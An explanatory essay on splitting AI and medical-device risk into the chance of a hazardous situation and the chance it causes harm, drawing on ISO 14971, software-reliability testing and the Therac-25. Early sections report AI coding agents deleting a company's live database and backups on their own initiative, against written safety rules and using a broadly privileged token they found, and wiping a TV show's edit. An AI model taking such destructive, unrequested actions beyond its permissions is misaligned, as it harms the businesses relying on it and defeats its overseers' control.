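# Splitting AI risk into the chance of misbehavior and the chance that misbehavior causes harm

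## Risk, hazards and faults: the ideas needed

Makers of medical devices sometimes estimate a product's risk in two stages. They estimate how likely a dangerous situation is to arise and how likely that situation is to injure someone, then multiply the two probabilities. People who assess AI models face a similar problem. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, sometimes does something it should not, and only some of those acts hurt anyone. If an assessor could estimate the two probabilities separately, multiplying them would show how often the agent causes harm. It is far from clear whether a method used for devices such as defibrillators also works for models that can attempt almost any office task, and the answer depends on a few terms that safety engineers use more strictly than other people do.

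A case from April 2026 shows why the two chances need separate attention. An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The Australian Computer Society reported that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said it then deleted a storage volume "entirely on its own initiative". The volume held the live data and the latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

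The deletion was misbehavior, meaning an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, whether the cause is an error, a person's misuse or the model's own aims. How much harm it caused depended on the agent's access and on how Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, handled deletion requests. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine with rights over the whole account, and Railway's programming interface carried out deletion requests at once. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same request for 48 hours, giving the customer time to cancel it. Railway recovered the data and then added the same delay to the programming interface. An agent just as prone to unrequested deletions would now do much less damage there.

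The episode caused harm despite the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and classes the event as an incident because the harm was real and not just potential. (The monitor labels this reasoning as AI-generated.) Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent wiped a finished season from a production server, so the show could not air.

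### Harm, hazard, severity and risk

The strict meanings come from ISO 14971, the international standard titled *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). A pot of water boiling on a stove can illustrate all of them.

The boiling water is a hazard, a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, such as a toddler walking up to the stove while the pot's handle sticks out over the edge. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and here it would be a scald. Severity is how bad the harm is, which for a scald can range from red skin that fades by evening to burns that need surgery. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the risk from the pot depends on how often such pots scald toddlers and how bad the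 scalds are.

A boiling pot is always a hazard, but most never hurt anyone, because few have a toddler within reach and many of those toddlers don't pull the handle. ISO/TR 24971:2020, a companion report to the standard, describes medical devices in the same way. A device causes harm only when a sequence of events produces a hazardous situation and that situation then leads to harm. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023). Harm can occur even when nothing is broken. The stove and the pot both work as intended, and the report gives the medical example of a defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock to the patient as part of its normal operation.

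One hazardous situation can also lead to different harms, or to none. The toddler may splash a hand or pull the whole pot down. For this reason, ISO/TR 24971 advises manufacturers to analyze severity and probability separately, and to describe severity levels without reference to probability. Its example of a five-level scale runs from "negligible" (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death). A death is rated catastrophic however unlikely it is, because its probability is estimated separately. An assessor who also lowered the severity rating because the death was unlikely would be counting its low probability twice.

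The same terms fit the PocketOS case fairly well. The hazard was the agent's power to delete stored data. The hazardous situation arose when a deletion request with no undo period reached the live database, and the harm was the outage and the missing bookings. Under ISO 14971, data counts as property, so losing a database is harm even when nobody is injured. The misbehavior was one of the events that led to the hazardous situation and the harm. If the token had given access only to the staging copy, the agent could have made the same unrequested deletion without putting anything of value at risk.

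Other fields define harm and hazards differently, which matters when comparing risk estimates. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the definitions in the main car safety standards. ISO 26262, which covers the electronics of road vehicles, defines risk almost exactly as the medical standard does, but it limits harm to physical injury of persons and hazards to those caused by malfunctions. Under that definition, the loss of PocketOS's database would not be harm. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" instead, which includes damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals. AI law also counts damage to fundamental rights as harm.

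Robotaxis in San Francisco show that a hazardous situation can be clear while the harm remains uncertain. Some of the vehicles stopped when they met conditions they could not handle, which lowered the chance of a crash but could block emergency crews. City responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person, yet each one risked delaying help and distracted crews during an emergency. The city could count these cases, but working out how many patients fared worse because of them is a different kind of task.

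The word "risk" has another meaning in AI standards. *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a specification on machine learning in medical devices, issued in Slovenia by SIST, points out that the general standards on AI terminology and AI risk management define risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives. That definition suits a company managing its business, where an uncertain outcome can be good or bad. It doesn't refer specifically to harm, so the two-stage method, which estimates the chance of harm, needs the medical definition instead.

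### ISO 14971 and the order of its steps

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the third edition of its risk standard for medical devices in December 2019. The catalogue entry for ISO (2019) lists it as confirmed in March 2025, so it is still current. Manufacturers use it to find a device's hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work over the device's whole life. It covers physical equipment and software that is itself a medical device. It also offers the process as possible guidance for makers of other products. ISO/TR 24971 adds worked examples and advice, but manufacturers can satisfy the standard in other ways.

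The process runs in a fixed order. One of the guidance's examples of risk control, a syringe meant for only one patient, can illustrate it.

1. The manufacturer writes down the intended use, which is the use the maker has in mind according to its own specifications, instructions and information. For a medical device this typically covers the condition to treat or diagnose, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the place of use and the way the device works. The manufacturer also lists reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses it did not intend but which readily predictable human behavior can bring about. For the syringe, reuse is the obvious one.
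2. It identifies the characteristics that affect safety, such as the fact that the needle enters the body.
3. It identifies hazards and hazardous situations. Here the hazard is biological contamination, and the hazardous situation is use on a second patient.
4. It estimates the risk of each hazardous situation. The guidance allows manufacturers at this step, without requiring them, to split the probability of harm into P1, the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the chance that it then leads to harm.
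5. It compares each estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk.
6. It reduces the risks that need reducing, and checks what risk remains.

Two of these steps require more judgment than they appear to. The standard requires manufacturers to have objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the levels, so two careful companies can disagree about whether the same estimated risk is acceptable. Under the guidance, a manufacturer should fix its criteria before the assessment starts, because otherwise the results could influence the choice of criteria.

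Risk control also has an order of preference, with safer design first, protective measures second and information for the user last. For the syringe, these are a mechanism that destroys it after one use, a clear sign that it has been used, and a printed warning. The guidance bases this order on how well each kind of measure is generally recognized to reduce risk. In a separate discussion of foreseeable misuse, it gives the example of a usability evaluation of a single-use device, in which users understood the warning against reuse and the risk behind it, but some were still likely to ignore it. Railway's 48-hour delay is a protective measure, since it leaves the agent unchanged but keeps a bad request from causing a permanent loss. The safety rules that PocketOS had written into the agent's project settings, which the agent broke, were closer to the printed warning.

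After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting information from sources such as complaints and adverse event reports, and revises its estimates when the evidence warrants it. These data may be the first good evidence on a new device. Under ISO/TR 24971, a qualitative rating by experts is preferable to a precise-looking but highly uncertain number until such data are available.

### Random and systematic faults

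Many hazardous situations begin with a fault, and the guidance divides faults into two types. A random fault has a physical or chemical cause, such as corrosion, heat or wear. One example is the failure of an integrated circuit inside a monitor. Circuits of the same model fail at different times, but a manufacturer can estimate the chance that one will fail by running enough of them for long enough and counting the failures.

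A systematic fault is a mistake made in a product's design, manufacture or maintenance. It causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. The guidance describes a software database whose designers did not plan for it filling up. Once the database is full, the program may write new data over the old. Every copy of the program has this flaw from the start, but a hospital that never fills its database will not notice it.

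Software has only systematic faults because a program is a set of instructions, which cannot wear out. Every copy is identical, however long it has been running. The computer running it can fail at random, and a damaged memory chip can corrupt the program stored on it, but that is a fault in the chip. Software failures can still look random because they depend on the conditions the program meets, and nobody knows in advance when, for example, a given hospital will fill its database. This is one reason many engineers doubt that anyone can estimate a failure rate for software.

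AI models are software, so their faults are also systematic, though they fit that group less neatly. Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, so someone can usually locate a systematic fault and correct it. A model's behavior comes from training on data, which adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network, and there may be no single faulty line to find. Many models also choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a sound answer one time and a bad one the next. This tendency comes from training rather than wear, and every copy of the model shares it.

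### General-purpose AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike specialized systems, which have one function or domain. A single general-purpose model can summarize a contract, write code and, as an agent, operate a computer. The report adds that agents pose greater risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

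A medical device has a stated purpose, and the rest of its risk analysis depends on that purpose. The maker of a blood analyzer knows roughly who will use it, on what samples and in what kind of room, and can list what might go wrong in those conditions. The developer of a general-purpose model knows far less about where people will use its product. In the PocketOS case, for example, Anthropic had trained the model, another company had built the coding tool around it, PocketOS had set the task, and Railway's settings determined whether anyone could cancel a deletion.

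Standards bodies have not yet explained how to apply the medical-device risk process in ISO 14971 to general-purpose models. ISO's June 2026 specification on applying the process to devices that use machine learning excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The process starts with a statement of intended use. A company that builds a narrow product on a general-purpose model can still write one for that product, but it is not obvious what the statement would contain for the model itself.

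## How the two-stage calculation works

The calculation is a single multiplication:

P = P1 × P2

The probability of harm, P, is P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance of the hazardous situation and P2 is the chance that it then leads to the harm in question. Suppose that in a million hours of cooking, a toddler walks up to an overhanging pot handle 20 times and is scalded one time in four. Multiplying 20 by 1/4 gives five scalds per million hours.

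P2 is a conditional probability, calculated only from the 20 occasions when a toddler was already at the stove. Multiplying P1 by P2 is therefore exact even if the two stages are not independent. Toddlers who wander up to stoves may also be more likely to grab things, but the formula still holds as long as P2 comes from those toddlers and not from toddlers in general. The result covers only scalds that happen this way, so a scald from a kettle needs its own P1 and P2.

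P1 needs a unit. ISO/TR 24971, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, lists several, including the probability per use, per device and per hour of use. The result has the same unit as P1, and confusing two units can cause large errors. For example, if a hazardous situation arises once in 100,000 uses and each device is used 1,000 times in its lifetime, the situation will occur with about one device in 100.

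### The exposed wire

The guidance's worked example is an insulated wire carrying 220 volts beneath the cover of a medical device. Four events have to happen before anyone is exposed to the voltage:

- cracks damage the insulation (probability 0.01)
- the insulation falls off the wire (0.1)
- the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1)
- the user removes the cover (0.1)

Multiplying the four gives a P1 of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. At this point, the user faces a live wire but has not touched it. The guidance puts the chance that the user touches it at 0.1, and anyone who touches the wire gets a shock, so P2 for discomfort is also 0.1. P2 is 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death.

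| Harm | P2 | P = P1 × P2 | Expected cases in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Burn | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Death | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The last column treats the probabilities as chances per use, although the guidance gives them no unit. On that reading, 0.1 seems slightly low for the third event, because most uses begin with turning the device on, but it may allow for the user's choices in the interface, which the guidance says also affect whether the bare wire is live. In 100 million uses there would be 1,000 hazardous situations, and 900 of them would hurt nobody. The cases in the table overlap, since people who suffer a burn or die also feel the shock, so adding the column up to 111 would count some people twice.

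The calculation of P1 requires independence, although the formula for P does not. The guidance describes the four events as independent and multiplies their probabilities. If they were not independent, each figure would have to be the chance of that event given all the earlier ones. The 0.1 for the insulation falling off makes more sense as a conditional probability, because insulation in good condition rarely drops off a wire. The figure for removing the cover is more of a concern, because a bare wire might make the device behave oddly, and people are more likely to open a device that is behaving oddly. If half of these users removed the cover instead of a tenth, P1 would be 0.00005 and every harm in the table would be five times as frequent.

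The assessor also has to decide where the first stage ends. The second edition of ISO 14971, published in 2007 and since replaced, gives the example of a cover left off a high-voltage terminal. One analyst may treat the missing cover as the hazardous situation, while another may count only a person's contact with the terminal. If the hazardous situation in the wire example began with the touch, P1 would fall to 0.000001 and P2 for death would rise to 0.01, which still gives 1 death in 100 million uses. But if one person estimated P1 using the earlier starting point and another estimated P2 starting from the touch, multiplying their figures would overstate the risk of death tenfold.

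### Several harms and several situations

Elahi (2022), in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, objects to a common shortcut in which manufacturers consider only the worst harm a situation could cause. If death is very unlikely but moderate injury is common, the shortcut hides the larger risk, and the manufacturer ranks its problems wrongly. Almost any injury can occasionally be fatal, so a list of worst cases makes every device look deadly.

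Elahi's own method sorts the outcomes into five classes: fatal, critical, major, minor and negligible. These do not overlap, unlike the harms in the wire example, and people who escape unhurt count as negligible, so the five P2 values add up to 100%. In a hypothetical example, an X-ray machine gives too high a dose in 1 of 100,000 applications. The manufacturer finds the share of overdosed patients who died, the share who suffered permanent injury and so on, and multiplies each by the same P1.

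Elahi also illustrates a direct estimate, made without P1 and P2, using 100 imagined reports of a balloon catheter that failed to deflate. One patient died, 4 had a stroke with permanent impairment, 35 needed emergency surgery but recovered, 45 had minor damage to a blood vessel, and 15 had only a slightly longer procedure. But these percentages describe what happens after a balloon has failed, so they are P2 values. To get the risk per procedure, the manufacturer still needs to know how often balloons fail. If a balloon failed in 1 in 10,000 procedures, the risk of death would be 1 in a million per procedure. Real reports would probably also overstate P2 for the serious harms, since a doctor has less reason to report a two-minute delay than a stroke.

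Most devices have many hazardous situations, and several of them may cause the same harm. To find the expected number of injuries, the manufacturer can add up the figures for each situation, whether or not the situations are related. To find the chance that a patient suffers at least one injury from independent harms, the manufacturer multiplies the chances of escaping each harm and subtracts the result from 1. Elahi takes three independent harms with a 1%, 5% and 2% risk of death. The chance of escaping all three is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92.2%, so the overall risk is 7.8%, slightly less than the 8% found by addition. For major injuries, with risks of 35%, 40% and 60%, addition would give an impossible 135%, while the correct figure is 84.4%. When the risks are around one in a million, the two methods give practically the same answer.

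### The probability and severity chart

The product of P1 and P2 is a probability that leaves out severity, so manufacturers often plot it against severity on a chart, with one point for each harm from each hazardous situation. The 2007 edition cautions that defining risk as a combination of probability and severity does not mean multiplying them. Manufacturers seldom give severity a number, because it is hard to compare the value of a death with that of a permanent disability.

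In practice the chart is usually a grid. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes an example with five probability levels:

- frequent: at least 1 in 1,000
- probable: from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000
- occasional: from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000
- remote: from 1 in a million up to 1 in 100,000
- improbable: below 1 in a million

On this grid, discomfort from the exposed wire has negligible severity and a remote probability, at the bottom edge of the remote level. The burn and the death are both improbable, although one is ten times as likely as the other. If an assessor plotted P1 by mistake, death would appear two levels higher, as occasional, which could easily change whether the manufacturer considers the risk acceptable.

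Elahi describes a simple way to compare whole devices by ranking each risk's severity and probability from 1 to 5, multiplying the two ranks, and adding up the results for all the risks. With this method, an improbable death (5 × 1) counts the same as a frequent inconvenience (1 × 5), and Elahi suggests using something more sophisticated.

The number of levels should depend on how good the estimates are. The guidance recommends at least three and cautions that grids with more than five can need far more data. When data are poor and experts rate probability in words, the levels are descriptions. In the guidance's three-level example, "low" means that harm is not likely to occur during the device's lifetime. Descriptions can't be multiplied, so a manufacturer that rates P1 "medium" and P2 "low" needs a rule for combining them and has to justify that rule.

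### The dispute over using the split at all

The split is optional, though ISO/TR 24971 calls it useful. The diagram showing P1 and P2 is in an annex to ISO 14971 that explains the standard without adding requirements. A manufacturer that can estimate only one of the two probabilities can cautiously set the other to 1. In October 2023, an anonymous member of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) asked on its forum whether the medical device industry was moving toward using separate probabilities.

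Bills (2023), a consultant, replied in *Probability of Occurrence* that P1 and P2 began as an educational tool for explaining why the probability of a failure differs from the probability of harm. The difference can be large. In the exposed wire example, the insulation cracks in 1 case in 100, but someone dies in 1 in 100 million. Bills connected this point to failure mode and effects analysis, a popular method in which engineers rate how likely each part of a design is to fail and how bad the effect would be. The method does not rate the probability of harm. It also considers only single faults, so it can miss hazards in normal operation.

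Dan O'Leary, a quality engineer, went further in the same thread and argued that nobody should ever use P1 and P2, calling the concept "pedagogical and not practical". O'Leary gave the example of an electrician who repairs a wall outlet and forgets to put the cover plate back. Later, someone plugging in a device touches a bare wire and gets a shock. O'Leary asked how anyone would estimate the chance that the electrician forgets the plate, or the chance that the next person touches the wire. O'Leary advised estimating P directly, as a range whose top is ten times its bottom.

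Bills and O'Leary agree on where the split came from but disagree about whether it has any practical use. The outlet example is a fair challenge, because few people have data on forgotten cover plates. But estimating the chance of a shock directly doesn't remove either unknown, and anyone who suggests a range for P has to consider both or guess. O'Leary also expects P1 and P2 each to be around 1 in 10,000, which makes their product extremely small, but P2 is often much larger. It is 0.1 for discomfort from the exposed wire, and in Elahi's invented list of harms, 84% of people with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm, die.

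Richard Vincins, a regulatory affairs executive, made a better argument for a single P in a parallel thread, *Probability of Occurrence* (2023). Companies often receive complaints that a product stopped working or that a patient was injured, and investigation may reveal nothing specific about what happened in between. Such complaints provide evidence about P but little about P1 or P2. Vincins thought the split might be easier in electronics, cars and aerospace, where companies can trace a failure to particular actions, especially if software is involved.

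Kevin Randall, a consultant, also usually works with a single P but did not accept that the split is always impractical. He argued that a manufacturer should use the separate probabilities if it knows them and can legitimately combine them. Another participant, Edward Panek, doubted that a company would do anything differently on learning that a situation leads to harm only 0.01% of the time. But in some cases that figure would change a lot. If the company had assumed a P2 of 10%, the new figure would move the risk down three levels on the five-level grid. Randall's position therefore seems the most reasonable, and it is closest to the guidance.

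O'Leary proposed checking the range for P against complaints, by dividing a year's harms by the year's uses. This works well for common harms but not for rare ones. A device with 100,000 uses a year and a true risk of 1 in a million will probably produce no harm that year. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance of a year without harm would still be more than one in three. The two devices would be hard to tell apart with this check, although they belong in different levels of the grid.

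### Uncertainty in the product

O'Leary was right that P1 and P2 are rarely single numbers. Suppose P1 is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and P2 is between 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying the two low ends gives 1 in 10 million, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1 in 100,000. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 100, although each estimate is uncertain by a factor of only 10.

The extremes are unlikely, though, because both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the errors in the two estimates are independent, even if the events themselves are not, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. Then 90% of the products lie between about 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200,000, a factor of about 23. If one optimistic expert supplies both estimates, the errors will tend to be in the same direction, and the wider range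 is more realistic.

Most of the uncertainty in the product comes from the less certain estimate. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the 90% range spans a factor of 100 for P1 and a factor of 10 for P2. The range for the product then spans a factor of about 170. Learning P2 exactly would reduce this only to 100, while narrowing P1 to a factor of 10 would reduce it to about 26. An assessor with a limited budget should usually start with the less certain estimate.

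O'Leary gave the difficulty of this calculation as a reason to avoid the split, describing the distribution of the product as the convolution of the two distributions. That is not quite correct. An ordinary convolution gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities, so it applies to the logarithms, because log P = log P1 + log P2. For the probabilities themselves, the right operation is a Mellin convolution, as *Mellin Convolutions of Products and Ratios* (2025) sets out for independent positive quantities. If f1 and f2 are the probability densities of P1 and P2, the density of the product at a value p is:

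g(p) = ∫ (1/x) f1(x) f2(p/x) dx

O'Leary illustrated the difficulty with two normal distributions, or bell curves. These are a poor choice for very small probabilities, because a wide bell curve extends below zero. If the logarithms of P1 and P2 follow bell curves instead, so does the logarithm of their product, and the assessor only has to add the two averages and the two variances. For other shapes, a computer can draw thousands of random pairs and multiply them. The integral is therefore fairly easy to compute, and finding sensible ranges for P1 and P2 is harder.

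### When splitting helps

Splitting is most useful when the two stages call for different evidence. In Elahi's X-ray example, service records could show how often the machine overdoses patients, while doctors and published studies are better sources on what an overdose does to them. Elahi recommends estimating P1 partly from the failure rates that parts suppliers provide, and keeping a separate list of P2 values for each harm. A company can reuse that list for other products, because a second-degree burn is much the same whichever device causes it. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent that sometimes deletes files might count unrequested deletions in tests, while the company storing the files knows how many deletions it can reverse.

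The split also shows which probability a safeguard lowers. Elahi gives two infection examples. Sterilizing an implant lowers P1 because it makes bacteria less likely to reach the patient. An antibacterial envelope around the implant lowers P2 because it makes bacteria less likely to cause harm, though it does not keep them out of the wound. An engineer with only a single figure for infections could not tell which safeguard a device needed more.

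These advantages disappear when the same people guess both numbers from the same experience. In that case, estimating a range for P directly takes less work and loses very little.

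## Why software failure probabilities are hard to estimate

In the exposed wire example, the first stage began with cracked insulation, and a manufacturer can learn how often insulation cracks by testing enough wire. If a programming mistake creates the hazardous situation instead, P1 depends on the probability that the program fails. Engineers who doubt that anyone can estimate this probability give two reasons. The first is that a systematic fault has no natural failure rate, because a program either contains the fault or does not. The second is that even if software has a failure rate, no practical amount of testing could show that the rate is low enough for the most dangerous applications.

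Safety standards differ on estimating software failure probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, warns developers not to infer a failure rate from how strictly they developed a program. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing. Daniels and Tudor side with the aviation standard and say that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0.

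### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input with the same stored data, so any failure will recur under the same conditions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that such a program is either correct or incorrect. But the assessor cannot predict which inputs will arrive and doesn't know which ones cause failure, since anyone who knew would fix the fault. A failure probability can describe both uncertainties without implying that the program behaves randomly.

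The calculation needs an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions a system meets in real use. Engineers call each occasion on which the system has to act a demand. The probability of failure on a demand is:

p = Σ Q(x) F(x)

Here Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every possible demand, so p is the share of real demands that trigger a failure. Nobody can list F(x) for a large program, but a tester can still estimate p by drawing demands at random from the operational profile.

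If an infusion pump's program miscalculates the dose for any patient lighter than 1 kilogram, its probability of failure, p, is 0.05 per patient in a neonatal unit where 5% of patients are that small. The same program has a p of zero on an adult ward. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one setting and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

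Daniels and Tudor argue that the model is usually wrong even for a single setting, because it gives every demand the same chance of failure. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Stored data can cause similar failures. A program that counts its own runs with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.

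Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions for using the statistical model. That seems right for the leap year, because four years in calendar order are not a random sample of dates. If a tester set the program's clock to a random date for each of 4,603 demands, the chance of never picking 29 February would be only about 4%, but the tester would have to think of varying the date. The counter overflow is harder to catch, because a tester who restarts the program before each demand will never see it. An assessor therefore has to justify the model for each program. Daniels and Tudor accept that it might suit a simple software interlock that stores no data.

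### Why counting bugs does not give a rate

An estimate of how many faults remain in a program is hard to convert into a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1984 study of faults in large software systems by E. N. Adams, published in IBM's research journal. About a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, while a program with a single fault that causes a failure every month would fail 60 times as often.

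Rare faults still matter when many people use the software. If 10,000 computers ran a program all year, a fault of the kind Adams found would cause about two failures a year in total.

Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs bring smaller improvements. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed, 0.26% after three, and 0.077% after six. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

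### How many tests a bound requires

If a program fails on some test demands, the share it fails on is an estimate of p. But developers of safety-critical software usually have to fix every known fault, so the final test has to be free of failures. Estimating p then means working out how small it must be for a program to pass that test.

Suppose the demands are independent and the program fails on each with probability p. It passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose also that the highest acceptable p is 0.001. For 99% confidence, n must be large enough that a program this bad would pass the whole test no more than 1% of the time:

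(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

The tester therefore needs 4,603 demands without a failure. A program with a higher p would be even less likely to pass. For small p, the number needed is close to 4.6/p, or 3/p for 95% confidence.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives the same figure of 4,603. Its example is software for safely shutting down a nuclear reactor. The utility company volunteered to show, separately from the licensing process, that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. It planned to test the software on 5,000 realistic demands produced by a simulator. The target was fairly modest because the reactor also had a simple backup system that used no software.

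A clean record gives an upper bound on p, but the true value may be much lower, since a perfect program would also pass, or higher than the bound. Littlewood and Wright caution against treating a 99% bound of 0.001 as the true failure probability, because the remaining 1% covers every value from 0.001 to 1. They prefer to calculate the chance that the system will work for a stated number of future demands. If an assessor initially considers every value of p equally likely, 4,602 clean demands are enough to establish the same 99% bound, but the chance of completing the next 4,603 demands without a failure is only one half.

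A single failure raises the required total to 6,636 demands. In practice the developer would fix the fault and test again, but Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test may not be cautious enough, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, their method would require 5,635 further demands without a failure. Allowing unlimited attempts is also risky, because even a program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands will eventually pass the original test by luck.

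### Rates of one in a billion

The same reasoning applies to software that runs continuously. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.01 gives t = 4.6/λ.

| Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Running time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4,605 | 192 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 46,050 | 5.3 years |
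| 1 in 1 million hours | 4.6 million | 525 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that also gives 4.6 billion hours for the strictest level. For a failure rate of 1 in a million hours, the table requires 3 million hours of testing for 95% confidence but only 460,000 for 99%, which looks like a misprint because higher confidence cannot need less testing. The formula gives 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence.

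The last row of the table is a real requirement in civil aviation, where rules call for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Running a thousand copies of the software side by side would shorten the test to 525 years, but Daniels and Tudor object that running many copies briefly is weak evidence of what happens when one copy runs for months.

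Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics. They considered a target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. Software that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure would not be enough for a reliable estimate.

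Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as developers remove bugs. Using data on six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli showed that checking for rare joint failures takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

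Butler and Finelli's result concerns real-time systems such as flight controls, which may process 10 inputs a second. A system that received one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if a tester could check 10 inputs a second. They thought this exception was of little help, because real systems are seldom so slow and so quick to test.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no information, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t0 hours without a failure is:

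R = t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of lasting 10 more hours but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. The assessor would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure to expect a 50% chance of it lasting a billion more.

An assessor with strong prior evidence can start with more confidence, but the test then adds little to it. In the simplest version of the model, someone who gives the program an even chance of lasting 1,000,000 hours will, after 1,000 hours without failure, give it an even chance of lasting 1,001,000. The two papers showed that testing before use could not establish this level of reliability for complex software, though they did not prove that software cannot reach it.

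### The numbers for the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) assigned very small probabilities to failures of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, despite the difficulty of estimating them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. AECL had installed only 11 of the machines. It had replaced many of the hardware interlocks on earlier models with software checks. The older Therac-20 contained one of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries.

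In March 1983, AECL analyzed the safety of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of events. The analysis gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 250 million, without justifying either figure. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained, so the figures apparently covered only hardware faults and random disturbances in the computer. They may have been reasonable for a damaged chip, but they didn't estimate how often the computer would fail dangerously once programming errors were included.

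AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours were representative and free of failures, they would justify 99% confidence only that the software fails less than about once every 590 hours on average.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch and redesigned the mechanism. It claimed that the new design improved the hazard rate by at least "five orders of magnitude", although it could not reproduce the fault. Four more overdoses followed, two of them on a machine in Yakima, Washington, that already had the new design. Leveson and Turner think that a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident too. They conclude that calculations like AECL's tend to leave out factors that are hard to quantify, even when those factors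 matter more than the ones included.

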